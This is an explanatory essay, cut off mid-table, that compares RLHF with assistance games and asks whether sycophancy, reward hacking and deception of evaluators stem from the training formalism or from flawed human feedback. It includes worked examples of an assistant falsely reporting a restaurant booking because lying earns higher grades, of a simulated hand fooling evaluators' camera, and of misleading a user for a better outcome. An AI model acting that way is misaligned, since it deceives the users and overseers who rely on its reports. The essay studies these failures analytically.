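# Do RLHF's failures come from its formalism or from the limits of human feedback?

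## RLHF, assistance games and the failures in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People compare samples of that output, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the system toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is attractive because people can often recognize a good result without being able to specify one. For example, most people can say which of two explanations of a tax form they prefer, though nobody has a formula for a good one. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described RLHF as the main way of preparing large language models for release, citing OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2-Chat as examples.

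Assistants trained with RLHF agree with users who are wrong, get high scores for work that is not good, and at times mislead the people who grade them. Some people attribute these faults to the formalism, the mathematical problem of learning a reward and then maximizing it. They usually want to replace it with an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant pursue one goal together and only the human knows at the start what the goal is. Others attribute the faults to the feedback. They argue that any method that learns from human judgments should run into the same trouble, because people err, can be fooled, and find some work too hard to check.

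### The three stages of RLHF

Training usually begins with a language model that has already learned to continue text from the web. Its policy, written $\pi_0$, assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt.

In the first stage the developer samples pairs of replies from this policy and shows each pair to an evaluator, who picks one. In a lightly adapted version of Casper and colleagues' notation,

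$$x_i,\, x_i' \sim \pi_0, \qquad y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, x_i', \epsilon_i).$$

The two replies $x_i$ and $x_i'$ come from the starting model. The verdict $y_i$ depends on the person $\mathcal{H}$, the two replies and some random noise $\epsilon_i$. Casper and colleagues also assume that the person's desires fit some reward function, which gives each reply a number for how good it is. They present all this as a simplification that departs from reality in several ways.

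The second stage fits the reward model. Verdicts are choices and the reward model has to output numbers, so something must connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. As Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, present it, a person with reward function $r$ picks $x$ over $x'$ with probability

$$P(x \succ x') = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(x))}{\exp(\beta\, r(x)) + \exp(\beta\, r(x'))}.$$

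The better a reply is relative to its rival, the more often the person picks it. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person chooses. At $\beta = 0$ the person is equally likely to pick either reply, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost never picks the worse one. With $\beta = 1$, the person picks a reply that scores one point higher about 73 percent of the time, and one that scores three points higher about 95 percent of the time. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores. Adding a hundred points to both changes nothing, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero.

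Fitting runs the formula backwards, from observed choices to the rewards that would make those choices likely. If $x_i^{+}$ is the reply the evaluator chose and $x_i^{-}$ the one the evaluator rejected, the developer adjusts the reward model $\hat r$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(\hat r(x_i^{+}))}{\exp(\hat r(x_i^{+})) + \exp(\hat r(x_i^{-}))},$$

often with an extra term that restrains the fit. (The $\beta$ has vanished because rescaling the rewards does the same job.) For each pair, the reward model implies some probability for the choice that the evaluator actually made, and the loss is large where that probability was small.

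The formula assumes that people make more mistakes on close calls than on clear ones, and that their mistakes favor neither side. With enough comparisons, errors of that kind average out. But if an evaluator reliably prefers the more confident of two answers, whatever their accuracy, the fitting procedure cannot distinguish that mistake from what people want, so the learned reward includes confidence.

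The third stage trains a new policy $\pi$ to produce high-scoring replies:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how differently two policies spread their probability over replies, and it is zero when they match. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained only on judgments of replies that the starting model tends to write. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models often learn to output nonsense that scores well.

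The solution to this maximization is $\pi^{*}(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\exp(\hat r(x)/\lambda)$. The trained policy's probability for each reply is proportional to the starting model's probability times a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score. Suppose two replies begin equally likely and the reward model gives one of them a score two points higher. The trained policy favors that reply by about 7 to 1 when $\lambda = 1$, and by about 22,000 to 1 when $\lambda = 0.2$. This push away from the starting model is usually called optimization pressure, and the example suggests how a small error in the scores can come to dominate behavior. In practice, developers repeat the stages, collecting new comparisons of the newer policy's replies.

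### What an assistance game is

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a different problem for a machine to solve. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from someone's behavior; the cooperative version is what researchers now call an assistance game. A human $H$ and an assistant $R$ (for "robot") act in the same world. The game has these parts:

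- a set of states $s$, each a way the world can be;
- two action sets, one for the human's actions $a^H$ and one for the assistant's actions $a^R$;
- a shared reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players receive;
- reward parameters $\theta$, which encode what the human wants and which only the human observes;
- a rule for how the state changes after both have acted, a starting distribution over states and goals, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

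Both players know the starting distribution, so the assistant begins with a prior guess about $\theta$. Dylan Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the players have the same goal, but the person knows it and the system has to learn it by interacting. $\theta$ can be anything that specifies the task. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues suggest in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that for a coding job it could be the set of tests that a solution should pass.

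Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define solving the game as finding the pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected return. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version the game lasts $T$ time steps. If $r_t$ stands for the shared reward that both players receive at step $t$, the return is

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T \,\big].$$

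The best pair of policies, one for each player, has the highest total discounted reward when averaged over many games, each with a new starting state and a new goal. Since the maximization covers both players, the way the human communicates is part of the solution.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person wants office supplies. She values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$. She moves first and can make two items in any mix. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Say her $\theta$ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. A robot that assumed she was acting alone would conclude from the two staples that $\theta$ is somewhere below one half and make 90 staples, which she values at 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives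 up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, which she values at 50. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between roughly 0.45 and 0.55, while a person acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. She has a reason to teach the robot without being told to, because its output counts toward her reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the word "solve" carefully, because the best pair of policies is what the two players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$, and real people do not start with an agreed strategy. Applied work therefore usually aims for less. Laidlaw and colleagues fix a human model, an assumed or learned account of how a person's goals and beliefs produce their actions, and search for the assistant's best response to it, meaning the policy that maximizes $J$ when paired with that model. How well this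 policy serves a real person depends on how well the model fits her.

The other obstacle is that assistance games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see part of the state, and that the assistant needs to track only the current state and its belief about $\theta$. Such problems remain very hard at any realistic size. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game, in which the human sees a hidden state and the assistant sees only the human's actions. Over many rounds, the players' average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63 percent, of what the best joint strategy in hindsight would have earned. The paper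 also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

### RLHF as a restricted assistance game

The office-supplies game has a learning phase, in which the human acts and the robot watches, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone. RLHF has the same structure. Milli and Dragan (2019) point out in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that, in general, learning an objective from human input is a special case of an assistance game. RLHF is the case in which the human makes all her moves before the assistant is deployed, her only moves are choices between two replies, she is assumed to choose by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the assistant then maximizes the reward that best fits her choices.

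Some of these restrictions may be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that once the assistant can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximize the average of the reward functions it still believes possible, weighted by their probability. A single reward function is then enough, provided it is that average. RLHF typically uses the best-fitting reward function instead, which can lead to a different action. Suppose the evidence leaves a 70 percent chance that a user would mildly welcome the deletion of some old files (worth +1) and a 30 percent chance that she would hate it (worth −10). Deletion is better under the most likely reward function, but its average reward is −2.3, so the assistant should leave the files alone. If it could still learn more, it would do better to ask her.

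Anyone who blames the formalism therefore owes an account of which restriction does the damage.

### Sycophancy, reward hacking and deception

Sycophancy is endorsing a user's stated or implied view when it is false or unsound. For example, a user writes that antibiotics should clear up her cold, and the assistant replies that this sounds like a sensible plan.

In reward hacking, a system scores well on the proxy reward, the score that training maximizes, but fails at what that score was meant to measure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most reward by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

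Deception of evaluators means output that earns a higher grade by giving the grader a false belief about the work. For example, an assistant fails to book a restaurant table but reports that the booking is done, and the grader, who sees only the chat, marks it as a success. The deception need not be intentional, since training can favor misleading output just because such output earned good marks.

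These failures overlap. The false booking is also a case of reward hacking, and so is flattery if the score was supposed to measure truth. But they differ in the human mistakes involved. With sycophancy, the evaluator may already have held the false belief, whereas deception creates it. Reward hacking need not involve a mistaken evaluator, since the vacuum robot could do it even if its scores came from a dirt sensor that worked perfectly. So an explanation might be right about one failure and wrong about another.

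### What people mean by "the formalism"

One complaint is that RLHF learns the reward first, then treats it as settled while training the policy. If the reward model is wrong about something, nothing in that second stage can reveal the error. Periodically collecting new comparisons reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

A separate complaint is that RLHF, as Laidlaw and colleagues describe it, treats the human as an outside source of feedback. In an assistance game, she is a player in the same environment, and what the assistant does now affects what she does next. In RLHF, the two conversations an evaluator compares usually differ only in the assistant's last message, so a clarifying question that would help three turns later is judged by how it looks now. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac similarly object that approval of individual outputs tends to neglect their later effects.

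RLHF also leaves out uncertainty about the reward. The policy maximizes one estimated reward and earns nothing for hedging or asking when that estimate might be wrong. This is separate from the order of learning and acting, since a developer can change either alone. Casper and colleagues list methods that train several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of doubt, which restores some uncertainty but still learns the reward first. Conversely, a developer could update the reward model continuously and always maximize its single best guess. One could also train over whole conversations with simulated users, which brings the human inside the environment, and still keep a fixed score throughout. An experiment that removes one of these three features gives little evidence about the other two.

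### What people mean by "the limits of feedback"

Some judgments are careless or biased. Evaluators who are paid per example have a reason to hurry, and they bring their own opinions to the work. Random mistakes are less of a problem because the Bradley-Terry model allows for them and they average out with more data, but biases that evaluators share remain however much data is collected.

Other judgments go wrong because the evaluator lacks information. Casper and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The evaluators watched flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. More careful evaluators would have made the same mistake, but a second camera might have prevented it.

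The hardest case is work that people cannot judge well even when they are careful and have full access. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

Casper and colleagues say developers can tackle evaluators' carelessness and missing information within RLHF. They call the difficulty of evaluating some tasks a fundamental problem, meaning that fully solving it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. That method isn't necessarily an assistance game, because the problem would also count as fundamental if the solution were a better way of checking work, under any formalism.

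### What each view predicts

Suppose a developer keeps RLHF exactly as it is but somehow obtains ideal feedback, with every verdict coming from someone careful and unbiased who sees everything relevant and understands it. Someone who blames the feedback expects sycophancy and deception to mostly disappear, since a flattering or false reply would now lose its comparison. Someone who blames the formalism expects a good deal of trouble to remain. The assistant would still guess where it should ask. The reward model would be right about every pair in its training data and could still be wrong about unusual replies, which is where optimization pressure sends the policy. (That last problem fits neither view neatly. It comes from generalizing from a finite number of examples, and an assistance game has to generalize too.)

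Now suppose the same fallible people took part in an assistance game instead of RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the assistant to lose its incentive to deceive, because its performance would depend on the true reward, not on anyone's approval. They also expect it to ask questions when it is unsure. Those who blame human feedback reply that an assistant in use never observes $\theta$, only what people say and do, and that a person who overlooks a bug supplies the same misleading evidence under either formalism. The assistant can discount that person's satisfaction if its human model includes the fact that people overlook bugs, but it becomes confident in a false conclusion if the model represents people as reliable. Milli and Dragan similarly warned against replacing the problem of specifying the objective with the problem of specifying the human, which may be harder.

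A fair test of whether RLHF's failures come from its formalism or from the limits of human feedback has to change one and hold the other fixed, which is easy to get wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how a language model might train in an assistance game for coding, with a reward based on test cases hidden from the human. Their proposal replaces the formalism, but it also replaces the human's judgment with a better check. An assistant trained that way might well stop hiding bugs, but so might an ordinary RLHF model whose graders could run the hidden tests.

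## The case against learning a reward first and acting on it afterwards

The objection to learning a reward first predates chatbots. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues began their 2016 paper with a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who start a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire." Inverse reinforcement learning looked like a way to get the purpose right. A robot would watch people, infer the reward they were pursuing, and then pursue it.

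Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in learning a person's reward first and acting on it afterwards. The first is that a robot that copies the reward of someone who wants coffee every morning will want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward instead of adopting it. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the inference assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were learning from her. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. The robot would learn more if she explained the steps and pointed out where the spare coffee is, and if it could ask about the button with the steam symbol.

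In an experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid on which some places were worth more than others. The robot inferred a reward function from the route, then started from a random position and acted alone. A human who went for the highest reward drove to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. A human who chose her route with the robot's inference in mind visited both valuable areas. The researchers repeated the comparison with 500 randomly drawn reward functions and measured how much reward the robot lost relative to one that knew the true function. The robot lost significantly less when the human had chosen the route with its inference in mind.

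But the robot in this experiment still learned a reward first and maximized it afterwards. All of the improvement came from a human who knew that the robot was learning from her. So the result supports the complaint that RLHF treats people as an outside source of feedback, and it gives no reason to merge learning with acting. (An RLHF evaluator has very little room to teach, since all she can do is choose between two replies that someone else has sampled.)

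Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, went further. He founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and its progress report, CHAI (2020), describes what he calls a new model for the field. In this model, there is no fixed, known objective at design time or inside the machine, and the machine keeps receiving information about people's preferences while it runs. Russell expects such machines to be cautious, defer to people, and let people switch them off. The assistance game is one way to make the model precise. The older approach is a special case in which the machine has no uncertainty left about the objective.

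A fixed reward that is nearly right may not be good enough. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that, under fairly general conditions, optimizing a fixed reward can reduce a person's utility by an arbitrarily large amount. The reward has to omit something she cares about, and that thing has to compete for resources with what the reward includes. Suppose a travel assistant has a budget of 2,000 dollars and a reward that covers the flight and the hotel but not meals. A better room always scores a little higher, so the assistant spends the whole budget on the flight and the hotel, leaving the traveler nothing for food.

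Hadfield-Menell proposes, among other remedies, letting the person keep changing the incentive while the system runs. This supports the complaint that RLHF treats a learned reward as settled, but it doesn't show that one policy has to do both the learning and the acting. The traveler could complain that the first itinerary left out meals, and the developer could fit a new reward model that includes them. Developers already do something like this when they collect new comparisons, though on Hadfield-Menell's argument the danger lies in what the system does between corrections.

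### Reward learning as a two-phase assistance problem

Rohin Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues argued directly for merging reward learning and action in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which Shah later explained on the podcast TalkRL. They compare two designs. In a reward-learning system, one module interacts with the person to estimate her reward, and another module acts on that estimate. In an assistance system, a single policy does both. It treats the reward parameters $\theta$ as a hidden fact about the world that influences what the person does, and it learns about $\theta$ only because doing so will help it assist her.

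Shah and colleagues criticize a strong version of reward learning. Their reward learner can ask questions and can pass on a full probability distribution over reward functions instead of one best guess, which makes it much more careful than ordinary RLHF.

They then show that this reward learner is an assistance game with restrictions. Split the game into two phases. In the first phase the assistant may only ask and the human may only answer. In the second phase the assistant acts and the human does nothing. If $D$ stands for the answers and $J_\theta(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns when the goal is $\theta$, the assistant's best policy for the second phase is

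$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P(\theta \mid D)}\big[J_\theta(\pi)\big].$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this averaging is optimal once the assistant can learn nothing more, and the reward learner makes the same calculation. The translation also works in reverse, so the two problems are equivalent.

Merging learning and acting can't hurt an ideal agent, because without the restrictions the assistant can still do anything it could do under them, including asking all of its questions first. The best unrestricted plan is therefore at least as good as the best restricted one. It remains to show that it is sometimes better.

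Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot should make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. As an invented scoring scheme, suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie earns 10 points, a wrong one earns 0, asking a question loses 1, and serving the pie late loses 3. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can guess the filling now, which earns 3.3 points on average, or wait to ask Alice and then start from scratch, which earns 6. A robot that combines learning and acting earns 9, because it can plan to ask partway through making the pie and choose the filling based on her answer.

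People often suggested to Shah that the system could alternate between, say, ten steps of learning and ten steps of acting. He and his colleagues concluded that this compromise doesn't work, because the two modules still plan separately. In the pie example, an empty crust is worth nothing to Alice as it stands, so a module that plans as if it will learn nothing more has no reason to leave the crust empty and will guess at a filling.

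Merging also helps the assistant tell which questions are worth asking. Shah imagines a household robot that asks Alice when she likes to have dinner, what color she would paint her house, and where she would want to hide if aliens invaded. All three questions are informative about $\theta$. A module that only estimates $\theta$ has no basis for excluding the question about aliens, because it has no information about what the robot will do.

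The last benefit is learning from ordinary behavior. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, a merged assistant can fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater right away. A reward learner could watch her bake the whole pie and then help with the next one.

The reward learner fails in the crust and well-chosen questions examples only because it must finish learning before it plans, so both support the objection to learning first and acting afterwards. The mixing bowl example supports the objection that RLHF leaves the person outside the environment. The reward learner was already uncertain about the reward, so adding uncertainty alone doesn't explain any of these benefits.

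It is less clear how much of this applies to RLHF. Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from how the trained system acts. By his account, developers could use human feedback to train a system that acts like either a merged assistant or a reward learner. In RLHF, it is the developer who learns a reward and then maximizes it. The resulting chatbot is a single network that replies to what the user has typed so far, and it doesn't have to consult a reward model first. Its structure allows it to start on the shared part of a job and ask about the rest later, but whether it does so depends on what its training rewarded.

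It is unclear whether anyone can build the ideal agent, because assistance games are so hard to solve. Shah said that the paper compares agents it assumes are optimal and does not cover how to build one. Lawrence Chan, who wrote the paper with Shah and others, wrote in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that assistance games had proved too hard to apply directly to large models. He also thinks that they weren't very fruitful as theory. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP in 2021 that assistance games were primarily an analytical tool. He said that designing a current system as the solution to one would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough. Shah has stopped working on the mathematics but still thinks that AI systems should reason in the merged way. His argument seems strongest as a description of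 how a good assistant behaves, and a developer might achieve that behavior without solving an assistance game.

### What a clarifying question is worth

A small example shows which part of RLHF discourages questions. A user makes a request that could mean A or B, and the assistant assigns probability 0.6 to her wanting A and 0.4 to her wanting B. The right result is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0, and having to answer a question subtracts 1 from either value.

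If the assistant guesses A, the average value is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. If it asks, it delivers the right result every time and the value is $10 - 1 = 9$. More generally, when the likelier reading has probability $p$, asking is better as long as

$$(1 - p) \times 10 > 1,$$

which means whenever $p$ is below 0.9. The left side is what the assistant expects to lose by guessing.

Now suppose an assistant treats the most likely reward function as the truth. It calculates that delivering A is worth 10 and that asking first and then delivering A is worth 9, so it never asks, even when the two readings are almost equally likely. This is the clearest support for the complaint that RLHF leaves out uncertainty, but fixing it does not require merging reward learning with acting. A reward learner that keeps both readings in its estimate and can ask before it acts would get the full 9.

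Merging learning and acting starts to matter when the assistant doesn't know whether the choice between A and B will come up. Suppose it comes up in one job out of five. Asking at the start of every job is worth $0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 1$ on average. Never asking is worth $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$. Asking only when the choice arises is worth $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$. An assistant that has to ask all its questions in advance can't follow this last plan, which is the best of the three, so it should never ask.

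RLHF often discourages asking the clarifying question even in the simple version of the example, because evaluators usually compare single replies and a question doesn't yet give the user an answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that evaluators tend to prefer a complete answer even when it assumes too much. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini each settled on one meaning of "football" without asking which was intended.

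Even a mild preference among evaluators can change the policy a lot. Suppose evaluators pick the finished answer over the question 60 percent of the time. The reward model then scores the answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41. With the KL penalty at $\lambda = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of guessing by $1.5^{10}$, about 58. If the policy guessed and asked equally often before training, it asks in only about one in 59 conversations afterwards, and each guess leaves the user 3 points worse off on average.

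### Judging whole conversations

In that calculation the evaluators judged a question before anyone had answered it. A developer can change that and still learn the reward first.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, had evaluators compare complete conversations instead of single replies. They argue that a rater can hardly tell whether it was better to answer or ask a question without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does with the response. One of their algorithms is a multi-turn version of RLHF. It fits a reward model to judgments of whole conversations, then trains the policy to plan several turns ahead, and they proved that it converges to the best policy for the learned reward. In simulated lessons where one model taught another, with judgments based on a written definition of effective learning,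 the multi-turn methods clearly beat the single-turn ones. Laidlaw and colleagues cite this paper when they complain that RLHF discourages clarifying questions, but the multi-turn RLHF in it still learns a reward and then maximizes it.

(A method that skipped the reward model and learned directly from the preferences did better still. That is some evidence against reward models. It is hardly evidence for assistance games, because that method also learned only from verdicts on finished conversations.)

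Zhang and colleagues trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to ask clarifying questions when needed. They used questions people had typed into Google, many of which have more than one reasonable reading. For each clarifying question a model proposed, a simulated user replied, the model gave a final answer, and the label depended on whether that answer was the one the user wanted. Ties went to the direct answer, so that the models would not learn to ask needlessly. Training on these labels raised F1, a measure of how well the final answers matched what different users expected, by 4 to 5 percent compared with training on single-turn preferences. The models also became about 3 percent more accurate at deciding when a question was necessary. The gains are modest, and some may come from better checking, since the new labels relied on known correct answers. But they show that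 an RLHF-style pipeline can teach a model to ask.

In the A/B example, though, longer conversations alone may not be enough. Suppose each evaluator plays a user who knows what she wants and compares a conversation in which the assistant delivers A immediately with one in which it asks first. The 60 percent who want A get 10 from the guess and 9 from the question, so they prefer the guess. The 40 percent who want B get 0 and 9, so they prefer the question. The guess wins by 60 votes to 40, although it is worth 6 on average and the question is worth 9, because the votes don't measure how much better one conversation was than the other.

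Oddly, evaluators who make more mistakes would help here. If they choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta = 1$, the users who want A pick the guess only 73 percent of the time, because a one-point difference is easy to miss. The users who want B almost never pick it, so the question wins about 56 percent of the comparisons. When $\beta$ is above roughly 1.6, the guess again wins most comparisons.

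Asking evaluators to score each conversation from 0 to 10 removes the problem, because guessing then averages 6 and asking averages 9. Zhang and colleagues' labels also remove it, because they count how many users ended up with the right answer, which is 6 out of 10 for guessing and 10 out of 10 for asking.

So RLHF can learn to ask questions if evaluators judge whole conversations and their judgments reflect what was at stake. Neither change alters the order of learning and acting, so a good part of the blame for missing questions belongs to how much of a conversation people judge and how developers combine their judgments. Someone who favors assistance games can fairly reply that this version of RLHF borrows from them, because training over whole conversations requires a user who answers back, usually a simulated one, which puts the human inside the environment. That is a good argument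 for treating the human as a player, but it doesn't show that separating learning from acting caused the missing questions.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on long conversations, covers a family of methods that extend preference training beyond single replies. The criticism that RLHF looks only one reply ahead therefore applies to common practice, which developers can change without giving up RLHF.

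### Why the true reward gives no credit for fooling the user

Laidlaw and colleagues base their argument about deception on the source of the score, which is evaluators' approval in RLHF and the true reward in an assistance game.

If the assistant that failed to book a restaurant table admits the failure, the user calls another restaurant, which is worth 6 to her. If it reports a successful booking, she turns up and finds no table, which is worth 0. Suppose a grader reads only the chat and gives 10 to a booking he believes in, 3 to an honest failure, and 0 to a false report he catches. If he catches one false report in five, lying earns an average grade of 8 and honesty earns 3. Lying earns the higher average grade as long as he catches fewer than 70 percent of false reports. Under the true reward, honesty scores higher however many he catches, because a false report never gets the user a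 table.

An assistant that maximizes the true reward has no reason to make its work look better than it is, but it might still mislead the user if a false belief led her to a better outcome. For example, if the news about the table would make her cancel an evening that she would have enjoyed anyway, keeping quiet could yield a higher true reward. The game removes the motive to win approval, which is the motive at issue when people accuse RLHF of teaching models to deceive their graders.

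A harder problem is that someone must compute the true reward during training. This is easy in a simulated game, such as the Minecraft house-building task on which Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant, because the developer chooses the goal and has direct access to it. For language models, they propose writing task descriptions, then having one model play a user with the task and another judge whether the conversation completed it. They claim only that the assistant would have "less incentive" to deceive, and this caution is justified because a judge that reads only the chat would accept the false booking, as the human grader did. Letting the judge look up the reservation would solve this, but, like the hidden tests for code, it would help RLHF just as much.

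The assistance game does differ from RLHF in how it treats the user's reaction. RLHF trains the policy to maximize her approval. In the game, her thanks are only evidence about what she wants, and the assistant can discount them if its human model allows for people being misled. The argument therefore supports the complaint that RLHF treats the human as an outside source of feedback. It doesn't support the complaint about missing uncertainty, since an assistant that was certain she wanted a table would still gain nothing by inventing one. It also doesn't support the complaint about learning the reward before acting on it. A system could learn $\theta$ correctly from evidence it couldn't influence, stop learning, and then act on it without any reason to fool her.

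## What experiments with assistance games have shown

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, most early experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer and used small two-dimensional grids, with tasks such as collecting lemons. Their own game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, and their results with it are the best evidence so far that training with assistance games can produce a useful assistant.

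### The Minecraft task

A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. The hidden goal $\theta$ is a blueprint of the finished house, which is shown to the person. The assistant sees only the world and the person's actions, and the two cannot talk.

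The reward depends on how many placements and removals separate the current structure from the blueprint. An action that brings the structure one step closer earns both players a point, and one that takes it a step further away costs them a point. (The vacuum robot's trick of dumping dirt and cleaning it up again would not pay here, because breaking a correct block costs the point that placing it earned.)

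The assistant can give some kinds of help while knowing little about the blueprint. For example, it can dig out a foundation once the person has outlined it. Adding the final decorations requires much more specific information.

### Why PPO failed and tree search worked

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that developers also use in RLHF. PPO tries out actions and makes the ones that lead to high reward more likely. It easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint. When it had to help a simulated person without seeing the blueprint, their first version built 0 percent of the structure.

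A small calculation suggests why the assistant trained with PPO learned to build almost nothing. Suppose the assistant's evidence implies a 60 percent chance that the blueprint has a stone block at some location and a 40 percent chance that the location is empty. Placing stone there is worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ points on average, but PPO receives either $+1$ or $-1$, mixed with whatever the person earned at the same time and whatever both players earn later. Early in training, the assistant's guesses are right much less than 60 percent of the time, so the clearest pattern in the data is that placing and breaking blocks loses points.

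With a lot of tuning, PPO got to 7 percent. One change was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, an algorithm that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by searching through possible continuations of a game. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the score. In an assistance game the score depends on a hidden goal, and the next state depends on what the person does. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs:

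- a probability for each action the assistant could take;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a probability for each block type at each location in the blueprint;
- a probability for each action the person might take next.

To choose a move, the search picks a possible action for the assistant, samples a response from the predicted human actions, and works out the resulting world. It scores that step by averaging over blueprints:

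$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\; \hat p(\theta \mid h').$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $h'$ is the history after both players have acted, and $\hat p$ is the network's prediction of the blueprint. In the stone example, the search can use the average of 0.2 directly instead of estimating it from noisy outcomes. During training, the algorithm runs 100 such simulations per move. The network then learns to imitate the moves the search favored and to predict the actual blueprint and human actions.

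With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house. The person needed 158 placements and removals, down from 200 when building alone, and the two finished more of the house. Turning the search off after training made no difference to these results, so AssistanceZero's advantage didn't come just from computing for longer before each move.

### Separate predictions, but no separate learning phase

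The algorithm that worked keeps goal prediction separate from action selection, while PPO had to learn both at once from a single noisy reward. This separation is different from the one between learning and acting, which is part of what advocates of assistance games object to.

AssistanceZero separates two computations within each move, whereas RLHF separates feedback and action in time. AssistanceZero revises its prediction of the blueprint throughout the game, as the person acts. The formula above also uses the prediction at $h'$, after the person's imagined response, so the search can account for the fact that the assistant will have more information later. The alternating modules in Shah's pie example could not do this.

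Training an assistant to predict the goal wasn't enough, either. When Laidlaw and colleagues also trained their best PPO assistant's network to predict the goal, the assistant's contribution fell from about 7 percent to about 3 percent. Apparently, the assistant also needed to use its predictions to plan.

The result counts against the idea that a merged assistant has to learn everything from an undivided reward signal. It provides little evidence on whether learning first and acting later is harmful, because the study didn't include an assistant that finished learning the blueprint before starting to build.

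### Eight models of a human builder

Training takes millions of moves, far more than real people could provide, so the assistant needs a simulated partner. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight.

Two of these human models learned to build houses by maximizing reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. The PPO model approximates a person who usually picks better actions but makes random mistakes. RLHF makes essentially the same assumption about evaluators, since the Bradley-Terry formula applies it to a choice between two options.

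Three more models imitated real people. They were trained on 18 sessions in which five people built structures, half of the sessions solo and half with an experienced Minecraft player assisting. One model learned from the solo sessions, one from the assisted sessions, and one from both. The last three models used a method called piKL, which starts from an imitation model and adds a search for actions that earn more reward. This keeps the behavior humanlike while correcting some of the small errors that accumulate when a model only imitates.

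The table compares four of the models with real people. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

| Builder | Prediction error | House complete after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
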